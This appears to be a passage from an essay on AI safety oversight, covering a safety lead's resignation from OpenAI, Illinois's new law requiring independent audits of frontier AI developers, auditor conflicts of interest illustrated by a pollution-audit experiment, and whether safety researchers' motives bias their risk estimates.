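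David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned in October. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and now takes less care than he thinks necessary as it "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use layers of backup so that one human mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026) adds that he expects that once AI agents act autonomously, developers will no longer be able to count on fixing problems as they appear.

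Robinson's complaint resembles Feynman's about the O-rings, since in both cases people took surviving past faults as a reason to expect to survive the next one. OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its test systems, working more with outside testers, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. That same week it had cancelled the launch of a new version of Astra because the model failed the company's own safety tests. The cancellation shows that OpenAI's assessments don't always match its wishes, but not how often a dangerous model would pass those tests.

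### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois will soon require some separation by law. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require independent audits of large AI developers. Advocates had wanted audits in the California and New York laws too, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the final laws left them out. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move away from relying only on what developers report about themselves.

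The annual audits become compulsory on 1 January 2028. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have proven expertise in the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and no financial conflicts. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted report. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.

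But the developer still hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be agreeable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) studied this problem in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, a two-year experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. Auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

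The experiment is strong evidence that who chooses and pays an auditor can change the findings. The danger is probably smaller for AI, because a large accounting or testing firm has more reputation to lose than a small pollution auditor. But errors in AI audits may be harder to detect. The Gujarat researchers could measure the smoke again and find out who had been wrong, whereas if a second AI auditor disagrees with the first, there may be no way to know which is right.

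Greenberg Traurig says that the audit reports must evaluate whether a developer substantially complies with the act and must assess its internal controls. An auditor could truthfully find that a company had followed every procedure it had promised to follow, while the model remained dangerous because the procedures were inadequate. Readers who see only "passed an independent safety audit" may conclude that the model itself is safe. The field also has little time to build the necessary expertise, since MultiState counts roughly a year and a half between the law's adoption and the first audits.

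### The motives of safety researchers

People who defend the companies can answer that critics have motives too. A researcher whose salary comes from AI safety grants would lose it if everyone decided AI was safe. Someone who has warned of disaster for ten years has a reputation to protect. The companies themselves sometimes stress how dangerous their products might become. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that sceptics see this as a way of making the products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his own warning was a "marketing stunt".

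Critics also point out that people who think AI is dangerous are the most likely to go into safety research. That is true, but it would make safety researchers more pessimistic than their colleagues even if they all judged the evidence fairly. Suppose 50 experts think the chance of catastrophe is 20%, another 50 think it is 2%, and all have reasoned honestly. If 40 of the worried experts and 10 of the others go into safety research, the average estimate among safety researchers is 16.4%. Among the 50 who do something else, it is 5.6%. A journalist who interviewed only one of these groups, or only the people building the models, would get a misleading average.

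One way to check whether motive affects a judgement is to ask people who don't have the motive. In September Hubinger put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Nolan compares this with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, most of whom did not work on safety. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not far from those given four years earlier by researchers without his job. The comparison is rough, because his estimate had a deadline and people who worry about AI may have been more willing to answer the survey.

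Some critics suspect that safety researchers settled on a gloomy conclusion first, because they give so many different arguments for it. That could be motivated pessimism, but one would also expect many arguments if advanced AI could go wrong in many ways, as a space shuttle can. We could tell the two apart by how people react when one of their arguments fails. Someone who thought a particular danger had a 20% chance of causing disaster should lower her overall estimate of disaster when the argument for that danger fails, as Hubinger did with the danger from predicting text. If her estimate never changes, it probably didn't depend on the arguments.

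Leaving a company doesn't prove that someone is right, either. Coxon and Robinson gave up well-paid jobs, which is good evidence that they meant what they said, but people can be sincere and still mistaken, as Clifford's accusers were.

The Illinois law addresses only one of these motives. An auditor who owned shares in Anthropic could not audit it, but a test of present financial interests alone would not exclude someone who had spent years campaigning against the company or who hoped to work there later. Excluding everyone with an opinion would leave hardly anybody who understands the models, so a more practical rule would require auditors to publish, before they see any results, what they expect to find and which findings would change their minds.
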